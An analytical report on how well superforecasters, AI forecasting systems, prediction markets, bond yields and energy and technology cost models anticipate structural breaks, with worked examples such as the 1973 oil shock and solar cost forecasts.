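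If few tournament questions involve structural breaks, the superforecasters' overall scores provide almost no evidence about how well they forecast across them. Suppose that 8 of 400 questions involve a break. On the other 392, superforecasters average a Brier score of 0.15 and ordinary forecasters 0.25, a 40% advantage. On the eight break questions, superforecasters do worse, scoring 0.80 against 0.60. Their average over the whole tournament is still 37% lower. From the overall scores, the organizers would correctly conclude that the superforecasters were better forecasters, but could not tell that they were worse at breaks.

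Forecasters also learn to expect the status quo from tournaments in which most questions resolve that way. This usually helps them, because most alarming news changes less than it seems to. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures traders shifted towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026). Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, presents this as discipline. If the collapse had set off a wider banking crisis, the same steadiness would have been a serious mistake. One success can't show whether the superforecasters recognized the shock as temporary or would have kept their forecasts either way.

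Superforecasters may still have an advantage after a break. Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that better forecasters are better at revising their beliefs in response to new information, which should help them adapt. But Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that accurate forecasters tend to revise in small steps, and a sudden break requires one large revision. Economists revised their growth forecasts in small steps as recessions began, and were late to see how deep those recessions were.

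### Taleb's objection

The former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb makes the more basic complaint that yes-or-no questions leave out how much an event matters. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), he and Tetlock argue that yes-or-no bets are largely immune to "Black Swans", Taleb's term for rare and extreme surprises, while most real gains and losses are not.

Taleb (2020) develops the argument in *On the statistical differences between binary forecasts and real-world payoffs*. One example, as retold by CAIA, an association of investment analysts, is a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. This can be rational. If there is a 90% chance of a 1% rise and a 10% chance of a 20% fall, the average outcome is a 1.1% loss. A tournament question about the market's direction would score the trader's 90% forecast but not the size of the possible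 fall, which was the reason for the bet.

The question "Will a new virus kill more than a million people?" resolves to "yes" whether the virus kills two million or fifty million. When a few huge disasters cause most of the total harm, a forecaster can therefore be well calibrated on such questions without knowing how much harm to expect.

By 2022, Taleb and co-authors had called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments were meant to help analysts with near-term political questions, never to assess extreme risks. They added that Taleb had himself praised Tetlock's earlier study, which also used Brier scores, for exposing overconfident experts.

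Their main argument is that forecasters and decision makers have different jobs. A forecaster tries to tell which events will happen, while a decision maker chooses how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real events. In a rough model of tournament performance, a decision maker who used superforecasters' probabilities and wanted to catch 84% of events would have to accept false alarms in 50% of the cases where no event occurs. With ordinary forecasters' probabilities, the figure would be 67%. On this view, Taleb is asking society to accept more false alarms, and better forecasts would reduce the number needed to catch the same share of events.

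The argument works well for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, but for very rare events, false alarms become overwhelming. If superforecasters could distinguish catastrophes just as well, and a catastrophe occurred in one case in 1,000, catching 84% of them would mean about 600 false alarms for every real one. Tetlock and colleagues accept that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested whether the methods help with extreme risks at all.

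They also have a good reply to Taleb. Taleb and his co-authors agree that some warnings are frivolous, so someone has to decide which ones to take seriously. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, also described a worst-case scenario. Anyone who dismisses that scenario has to judge it extremely unlikely, which means estimating a probability, even without writing down a number.

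Part of the problem is how tournaments score forecasts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%. This hundredfold error raises the expected Brier score by only 1%. It raises the expected logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, by about 65%. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes. It penalizes overconfidence more severely, but the forecaster would still probably have to answer dozens of such questions before anyone noticed the mistake.

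Taleb is right that tournament scores are not evidence of skill at forecasting extremes. This matters for structural breaks because their size is often the hardest thing to predict. Tournaments can measure more of this skill by asking forecasters for a range of values, as the COVID-19 hubs did. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add such questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

### AI forecasters reach the human level

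By July 2026, AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench, which has two types of questions. A program writes "dataset questions" from templates, using series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first named system the Institute had seen do so.

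Across all questions, Cassi's system did slightly worse than the superforecasters. If the two were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are compatible with equal skill but don't prove it.

Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise them, although they normally work in teams and update often. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The Institute itself warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

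The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by recruiting professional forecasters afresh for each contest. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the ten professionals led the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero is a tie. The *p*-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the near-tie applies only to the best systems.

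Bots have also done well in open competition. On 20 August 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches because the entrants do not compete under strict head-to-head conditions.

### Why parity may not survive a break

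AI systems have earned these results on short-term questions, the kind that made superforecasters famous. Metaculus reports that the 297 scored questions in its spring 2026 bot contest all resolved between January and May. A lasting change that began during those months would have had little time to affect the answers.

De Neufville thinks the great advantage of AI systems is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis, which people rarely have time to do. This helps with ordinary questions, but after a structural break many of those frequencies are out of date. A system that relies on 50 years of base rates may then be more confident in a wrong forecast than a person who has only read recent news.

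AI systems can also read the news, and far more of it than people can. De Neufville describes one that read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian election board documents and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Human volunteers seem to have gained an advantage over epidemic models by knowing about a lockdown before it affected the data. An AI system that checks thousands of sources every day might notice such a change sooner than any person could. This would help it adapt to a break, though not necessarily foresee one.

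Some AI systems may also get their accuracy from copying market prices. Good Judgment cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that mostly repeats the market price will be wrong whenever the market is wrong. Good Judgment notes that nobody has established how much the current leading systems do this.

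Parity with superforecasters is also only a relative measure, so an AI system that matches their skill will miss the structural breaks they miss. For example, Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that superforecasters and AI systems have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

ForecastBench could provide a better test because its dataset questions come from series that continue after the questions close. Researchers could later identify the series that shifted and compare each forecaster's accuracy before and after the first sign of the shift. They would also have to score the stable series, so that false alarms counted against forecasters.

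### Conditional questions

In a conditional question, forecasters estimate the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Such questions matter for structural breaks because they test whether forecasters understand the consequences of a break separately from whether they foresee it. In 2018, someone who thought a pandemic very unlikely could still have sensibly estimated how one would affect air travel.

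Little is known about how well AI systems answer conditional questions. Alexander, a blogger who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the Institute tested this in about late 2025 and that AI systems then did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new benchmark. They thought AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters in November 2026, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. This is a second-hand account of tests on older models, so current systems may be considerably better.

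Scoring conditional forecasts is slow because a question counts only if its condition comes true. If a tournament asked 200 questions whose conditions each had a 5% chance, only about ten would be scored. The conditions that matter most for a structural break are often much less likely than 5%.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead a decision-maker. Alexander gives the example of a bad economy that causes voters to elect Democrats and then continues into the following year. The economy would be worse in the cases where Democrats won, but electing them would not have made it worse. To find out whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences, the Institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a civilization-building strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again as often as they like. They could study structural breaks in the same way, for example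 by giving one player gunpowder centuries early. However, forecasters can look up Freeciv's rules, which they can't do for a real economy.

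## Prediction markets and financial markets

Market prices should give good forecasts because traders can act on news within seconds and lose money when they are wrong, whereas tournament forecasters risk only their scores. In prediction markets, people trade contracts on particular events. Share and bond prices depend on events less directly, but far more money is at stake in those markets, and their price records cover many more structural breaks.

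### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market contract might pay $1 if an event happens. If it trades at 30 cents, people read the price as a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thought the chance was 40% could expect to gain 10 cents by buying, and this buying would push the price up.

That reading assumes that a dollar is equally valuable whatever happens. Suppose a severe recession has a 10% chance, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to traders in the recession, when many of them have lost money elsewhere. Ignoring interest, they will pay about 18 cents for a contract on it, since 0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.18. The extra 8 cents is a risk premium they pay for insurance. Prices are too low, rather than too high, for a break that makes people rich. If an extra dollar is worth half as much after an AI boom, a contract on a boom with a 10% chance will cost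 about 5 cents. A contract on human extinction would be worthless however likely extinction was, because nobody would be alive to collect.

Long waits also distort prices. If safe bonds pay 4% a year, a five-year contract that pays a dollar at the end and no interest will cost only about 82 cents, even when the event is certain. Long waits can keep long shots overpriced too. A trader who sees a contract at 5 cents and thinks the true chance is 2% can bet against it by paying 95 cents for a 98% chance of a dollar. The expected gain is about 3% over five years, compared with 22% from bonds. Some exchanges reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions.

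*Prediction Markets Beat Professional Forecasters*, a blog post by the betting-data company SportsGameOdds, describes research in which cheap contracts on the American exchange Kalshi won far too rarely to break even after fees. With a one-cent fee, a 5-cent contract breaks even only if the event happens 6% of the time. Expensive contracts made small profits. This pattern, called the favourite–longshot bias, was first documented in horse racing in 1949.

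### A million resolved forecasts

Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University tested how well such probabilities match outcomes, using 1,014,122 forecasts from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Polymarket is a cryptocurrency-based exchange, Manifold mainly uses play money, and Metaculus collects probabilities without trading. The forecasts spanned ten years, 12 domains, and horizons from a few hours to several years.

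Overall, events with a forecast probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, according to the published paper's summary, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). The forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They then became more accurate, mostly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

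The platforms' systematic errors were in areas that matter for structural breaks. NEWSru.co.il reports that they overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events related to elections.

The overestimates could appear even if traders judged the risk of war correctly. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a major war that would settle hundreds of contracts as "yes" at once. About 60% of decades would contain no such war, and in those decades even accurate prices would look too high. Ten years is too short to measure reliably how often such rare events happen, even with a million forecasts.

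### Errors by subject and horizon

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined where prices go wrong, using 292 million trades on 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the Kalshi trades by subject, time left and trade size, and fitted an equation to each group:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If *a* is zero and the slope *b* is 1, the price equals the probability. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table shows some of the Kalshi slopes.

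| Subject | Under 1 hour left | 12–24 hours | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

If *a* is ignored, a price *p* corresponds to a probability of *p^b* / (*p^b* + (1 − *p*)*^b*). A political contract at 70 cents with a week to a month left has about an 83% chance of paying out, while a weather contract at 70 cents in its last hour has about a 64% chance. The correction is larger, relative to the price, for long shots. A political contract at 10 cents with more than a month left has only about a 2% chance, so taking the price at face value overestimates the chance fivefold.

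Time left accounted for 30% of the variation in the slopes, and subject for 15%. Another 26% came from differences in how each subject's slope changed over time, and 17% from trade size. Together these explain 87%, but the model used 72 parameters to fit 216 slopes. Adjusting for the number of parameters lowers the share explained to 81%.

On Kalshi, prices were less well calibrated in large political trades than in small ones. The calibration slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. Le suggests that confident partisans on both sides make large bets that cancel out, which keeps the price near 50%. Polymarket showed no significant difference between large and small trades, although its political prices were also too close to 50%.

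The number of trades makes the political evidence look stronger than it is. Contracts on the Electoral College were among those with prices too close to 50%, and one presidential election settles them all. Millions of trades may therefore reflect only a few independent outcomes. Politics made up 3% of Kalshi's contracts, while cryptocurrency, sports, finance and weather made up 93%, so a good average across all contracts is weak evidence about political ones.

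Markets don't always beat other methods. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that its own superforecasters did better than Polymarket on central bank decisions.

### Why calibration is not foresight

If a market gives a 5% chance to each of 100 possible structural breaks and five occur, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used it to tell which five to prepare for. Its Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Suppose a second market gives 50% to ten of the breaks, including the five that occur, and 0% to the other 90. It is also perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.025, and a government that followed it would have had only ten breaks to prepare for.

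Gilead's team found that forecasts were calibrated long before they became good at distinguishing events. Traders can be well calibrated early in a contract's life even if they know little more than how often similar events occur. The team's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggests that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". That may be true of frequencies, but people worried about a structural break want to know whether a particular break is coming, or whether the frequencies are about to change.

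Prediction markets may be more useful as alarms. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* describes risk monitoring as their most straightforward benefit, with questions such as whether an American bank will fail by the end of the month. A sudden rise in the price can alert people who don't follow the subject. But someone has to think of the question first, and a market with a deadline a few weeks away can give at most a few weeks' warning.

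### Prices before four crises

Prediction markets are too new to have been through many structural breaks, so the longer record comes from stocks and bonds. Prices have to move well before a crisis to suggest foresight, because a quick move once it begins shows only that traders adapt.

After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, government bond prices hardly moved for more than three weeks. The historian Niall Ferguson found that investors in the great powers' bonds began to demand much higher yields only in the last week of July, giving about a week's warning of a general war. The London and New York stock exchanges had both closed by the end of 31 July, leaving no official prices to consult, and London's stayed closed until January.

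Credit markets gave much more warning of the 2008 crisis. For years, banks had charged each other only about 0.1 percentage points more for three-month loans than the expected overnight rate. That gap jumped in August 2007 and reached almost one percentage point in September, a year before Lehman Brothers failed. In January 2008, economists were still forecasting normal American growth for 2009.

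Share prices reacted more slowly than credit markets. The S&P 500 index of large American companies reached a record in October 2007, two months after the trouble in credit markets began, and then lost 57% by March 2009. Lehman's shares fell from about $86 in February 2007 to $65 at the end of that year, so investors thought the bank was weaker but not about to fail. The shares closed at $3.65 on the last trading day before its bankruptcy in September 2008. Lenders reacted months before most forecasters did, but only after mortgage losses had become public and the crisis had begun.

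In 2020, the S&P 500 set a record on 19 February, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan. It then fell 34% by 23 March. By the end of May it was only about 10% below its peak, while Schorfheide and Song's statistical model was forecasting a long slump. Investors were late to see the pandemic coming but soon recognised that much of the damage would be temporary. Comparing share prices with the model's forecasts is inexact, because share prices reflect profits over many years and central banks had cut interest rates.

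Bond investors also missed the inflation surge. Inflation-linked bonds compensate their owners for rising prices, so the gap between their yields and those of ordinary bonds is a rough forecast of inflation. In May 2021 the gap on five-year American bonds was about 2.6% a year, which implied that prices would rise by about 14% over five years. Prices rose by about 17% in the first three years. Investors' true forecast was probably even lower than the gap implied, because the gap also includes risk premiums, and investors normally pay extra for protection against inflation.

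Four famous crises are a biased sample, because crises that surprise people are more likely to become famous. The sample also excludes false alarms. American share prices fell by about 20% in one day in October 1987, and no recession followed until 1990. The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. A trader who sold at every large fall would have escaped part of the 2008 crash but gained nothing by selling in 1987.

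### Real interest rates and transformative AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that bond prices can show when investors expect transformative AI. They argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to raise world economic growth above 30% a year or to cause human extinction.

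Their argument starts from people's preference for steady living standards. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. Someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to save either. If many people save less and try to borrow more, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. If markets combine information well, low long-term real rates mean that investors don't expect either outcome soon.

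The simplest version is an equation known as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people discount the future, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to let consumption vary over time. With *ρ* = 1% and *σ* = 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, close to the level in rich countries when the paper appeared, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction raises *ρ*, because people value the future less if they may not live to see it.

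The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of the boom, but investors might only give it some probability by a given date. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, by the time a ten-year bond matures, an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them because they will either be dead or have nearly everything money can buy. They will then pay 10% less for the bond, which adds about 1.1 percentage points a year to its yield. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

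| Chance that the payment is worth almost nothing | Added yield, 10-year bond | Added yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

These are the largest increases each probability can cause in this way, because the value of a dollar can't fall below zero. If investors saw a 50% chance of such an outcome within ten years, ten-year real yields should be close to 9%, which would be easy to see. A 10% chance within 30 years would add only 0.4 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in interest rates. Low rates are therefore strong evidence against a confident expectation of imminent transformation, but weak evidence against a modest chance of one.

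Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected growth and inflation in 89 countries. When expected growth was higher, real rates were higher too, and higher rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But inflation-linked bonds are fairly new (the American data begin in 1999), so the ten-year periods overlap heavily and contain little independent evidence. The growth differences were also small, usually a few percentage points at most, and a relationship estimated from them might not hold at 30% growth.

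### Reasons rates might not rise

Uncertainty can lower interest rates, because people may save more as a precaution if a technology might make them much richer or much poorer. A version of the equation that allows for this subtracts the variance of growth divided by 2*σ*² from the interest rate. With *σ* = 1 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that lowers the rate by 2 points. Chow and colleagues accept that a large enough increase in uncertainty could outweigh the effect of faster expected growth.

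They also concede that growth might not make an extra dollar less valuable. New goods could give people new reasons to spend. For example, even a rich person in 1900 could not buy antibiotics. People might also care mainly about how much they have compared with their neighbours. In either case a boom wouldn't reduce their desire to save, though a risk of extinction still would.

Who receives the gains may matter even more. If AI makes its owners rich while others lose their wages, the owners may hold shares, and worried workers may buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model with different kinds of households in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. A forecaster who relied on bond yields would then miss the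 boom.

Interest rates also depend on how many assets people want to hold and how many are available. Silicon Continent's *r without g* cites an estimate that ageing, inequality and slower growth raised American demand for assets by 415% of GDP between 1950 and 2024, while supply rose by only 31% of GDP. As a result, long-term real rates fell substantially. A reversal of these trends could raise rates even if investors did not expect transformative AI, and their continuation could hide the effect on rates if investors did expect it.

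Finally, the market may be wrong. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish offered two explanations for low 30- to 50-year real rates: either transformative AI was unlikely in that period, or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood. A trader who believes the second can bet that bond prices will fall, and can profit once other investors change their minds, even before transformative AI arrives. But that could take years, and losses in the meantime could force the trader to give up.

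### What yields and AI shares have done

The real yield on ten-year American inflation-linked bonds rose from about −1% in 2021 to about 2% in 2023, and was still close to 2% at the end of 2025. Most of the increase came in 2022 before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. A 2% yield is far below the real interest rate that the Ramsey rule gives for explosive growth.

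Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if progress in AI had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

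Yields fell mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner, and changed little when the forecasters moved their date later. In the simplest model, the average decline means that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It seems odd that good news about AI would make investors expect slower growth, though it might reassure them about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss ways yields could fall while investors expect faster growth. For example, the gains might go mostly to wealthy savers, or stronger government finances might make Treasury bonds safer.

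PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* attributes about half of the decline around releases to a fall in term premia, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. That half reflects a change in the return investors require for taking risk, not in the interest rates they expect. PIMCO is a large bond investor, and its estimate depends on a Federal Reserve staff model.

The release-date results also need some caution. Thirty permanent declines of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered yields by three points, yet the ordinary ten-year Treasury yield was close to 4% at both the start and end of the period. Either other forces pushed yields back up or the effects faded. The 30 periods of six weeks each also add up to more than three years, so many of them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used regressions to separate them and found that the result did not come from just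 one, two or three releases.

AI share prices have moved much more. The market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from about $360 billion at the end of 2022 to $5 trillion in October 2025. Investors expected large profits from AI, but one company's profits can grow enormously without AI transforming the economy. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study in which Wachter and Wachter argue that technology companies' spending on AI implies high expected economic growth, with large uncertainty.

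Even a boom in the whole stock market would be hard to interpret. A dollar of profit 20 years from now is worth 67 cents today at an interest rate of 2%. If transformative AI tripled that profit but raised the interest rate to 8%, the three dollars would be worth 64 cents today. A risk of extinction would lower share prices further, which is why Chow and colleagues prefer to watch real interest rates.

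Bond yields might still give little warning of transformative AI. In 1914 and 2020, investors changed prices only once the danger was plain, and then did so within days or weeks. If they respond to AI the same way, long-term real rates will stay low until evidence of the transition is public.

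## Past forecasts of technology, scored against what happened

Power stations take years to build and then run for decades, so governments and utilities have long paid for energy forecasts that look 20 years or more ahead. Many of the forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s ended in 2000 because it was a round number. A structural break came in October 1973, when Arab oil producers stopped exporting to the United States, and American energy use never returned to its old path.

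### Energy forecasts and the oil shock

In the last official American forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, Dupree and West (1972) predicted that the country would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000. It used 103, according to *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002). Dupree and West had assumed that energy use would grow 3.6% a year, roughly the rate of the previous two decades, but growth averaged about 1.2%. This slope break was enough to make the 28-year forecast almost double actual use.

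Forecasters had good reason to trust the old trend, because energy use had risen in step with economic output for decades. After the embargo, Americans began to use energy more efficiently, so output could grow with much less extra energy. Economic growth also slowed. Forecasts that multiplied expected output by the old ratio of energy to output therefore overestimated both output and the energy needed to produce each unit of it.

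Dupree revised the forecast in 1975 to allow for higher prices and new policies, but the new figure of 172 exajoules was still about two-thirds too high. It implied growth of 3.3% a year from the country's 1975 energy use of about 76 exajoules, hardly different from the growth rate in the original forecast.

More elaborate models did no better. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast energy use of 168 exajoules in 2000. They had assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual ones, so prices can't explain the error. Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner later found that models of this type gave the right energy use only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models did not let technology respond to events, so only prices that high could hold demand down.

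Craig and colleagues give another example of how much a model's results depend on its assumptions. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria spent several years and millions of dollars on an energy study. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced its results almost exactly using only a hand calculator and a few of the study's key assumptions. The model's complexity had added very little to the results and had made its assumptions harder for outsiders to check.

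Some forecasts were right partly by luck. A 1963 study by the research group Resources for the Future got energy use in 1980 about right because its growth rate was too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s. Its forecast for 2000 was 37% too high. In 1976 Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, published a scenario that matched energy use in 2000 almost exactly, when nearly every other forecaster expected far more. But the scenario had energy use falling by then, when it was rising by 1.7% a year. It also had renewables supplying 26% of energy (they supplied 7%) and nuclear power none (it supplied 22%). Lovins was right about the scenario's main point, the potential for efficiency.

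A few planners did foresee part of the change. Before 1973, the oil company Royal Dutch Shell had worked through scenarios in which a handful of oil producers gained much more power over the market. This helped its managers respond quickly to the embargo that followed, although the scenarios had not predicted its timing. In the late 1970s, California state analysts noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning, and correctly concluded that electricity demand would grow more slowly.

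The energy analyst Chauncey Starr extrapolated the share of American energy used to generate electricity. It had been growing by 2.6% a year, which would have taken it to 50% by 2000, but the actual share that year was 33%. The same trend would have taken it past 100% in about 2027, so the trend had to end at some point, but no one could tell when from the arithmetic alone.

In 1978 the political scientist William Ascher, whom Craig and colleagues quote, complained that forecasters had no good guidelines for choosing a method in advance and could show only in hindsight which one would have worked. He expected short-range forecasts to improve but long-range ones to stay about as inaccurate, because society changes quickly and unexpectedly.

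### Technology costs as a random walk

Forecasters who can't predict breaks can at least measure how wrong a simple method tends to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They treated the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change in *y*), and *n* is a random shock with a standard deviation of *K*. A drift of −0.10 means costs fall by roughly 10% a year. Each shock changes the cost permanently, so each forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average past change.

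If the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error *τ* years ahead is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift, multiplied by the horizon. With a short record, this term soon becomes the larger one. The table shows the typical error for *K* = 0.15 as a factor, so 2 means that the cost typically turns out to be about twice or half the forecast.

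| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | Drift estimated from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 2.34 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made for past dates using only earlier data. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from just six years of cost data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicted. Years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to cluster, so the shocks canceled out more slowly than independent ones would.

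They therefore added a parameter for these runs of good and bad years, and the adjusted formula fitted the errors well at almost every horizon. It fitted well partly because they had chosen the parameter to match those same errors. But a single parameter cannot easily match 20 horizons unless the basic formula is about right.

Using more history also made the forecasts more accurate, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail. If breaks in technology trends were very common, older data would have made the forecasts worse. They conclude that breaks do occur, but are not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

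Farmer and Lafond's data probably make technology look steadier than it is. Of the 53 series, 39 are for chemicals and metals, and the chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so the hindcasts for those products end just before the oil shock raised the price of their raw materials. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, which a forecaster in 1960 could not have known.

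For example, they forecast the 2030 cost of solar panels from the 2013 cost of $0.82 per watt of capacity. With a drift of −0.10 over 17 years, the central forecast is 0.82 × *e*^(−1.7), or about 15 cents per watt. The noise *K* is 0.15 and the drift comes from 33 years of data, so the simple formula gives a squared error of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58. The typical error is the square root, 0.76, or a factor of 2.1. Adjusting for runs of good and bad years raises it to 1.03, a factor of 2.8.

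The 95% range for 2030 therefore runs from about 2 cents to $1.18. Even with a steady record of more than 30 years, the method gave about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, because such a price would be 1.7/1.03 = 1.65 standard deviations above the forecast.

By 2024, Chinese factories were selling solar panels for about 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 money. The central forecast for that year was 27 cents, and the 95% range went down to about 6 cents. Prices fell much faster than the trend, but the 2024 price was still within the range.

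### Experts, models and solar power

Governments more often ask experts for cost forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) tested forecasts by experts and statistical models from various past years against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and the models' central forecasts were closer.

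Both the expert and the model-based forecasts underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, where government policies, social pressure and market forces were all pushing costs down. The model-based forecasts captured uncertainty better, but they didn't predict the change. For 2030, the experts' ranges were again mostly narrower than the models'.

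In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, by contrast, progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although data that far out were sparse. A forecaster who had learned from the older technologies to expect a slowdown would have made the solar forecasts even worse. The direction of the error depends on which technologies and years the researcher studies.

Official outlooks repeatedly underestimated solar power, the best-known being the yearly outlooks of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. In edition after edition, the IEA projected that annual solar installations would stay near their current level, while actual installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023. The IEA was effectively using a no-change forecast for a quantity that was growing exponentially. It can reply that its main scenarios show the effect of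 existing policies and are not forecasts, but many people used them as forecasts.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most models of energy and the economy, not just one agency's, have projected too little renewable energy at too high a cost. A more recent data collection, *Clean technology cost projections*, reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. Modellers failed to foresee how fast solar costs would fall, and they were slow to adapt even after years of evidence.

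Forecasts based on production might adapt faster than forecasts based on time. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A generalized form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, was close behind. When production grows at a steady rate, the two rules are almost impossible to tell apart.

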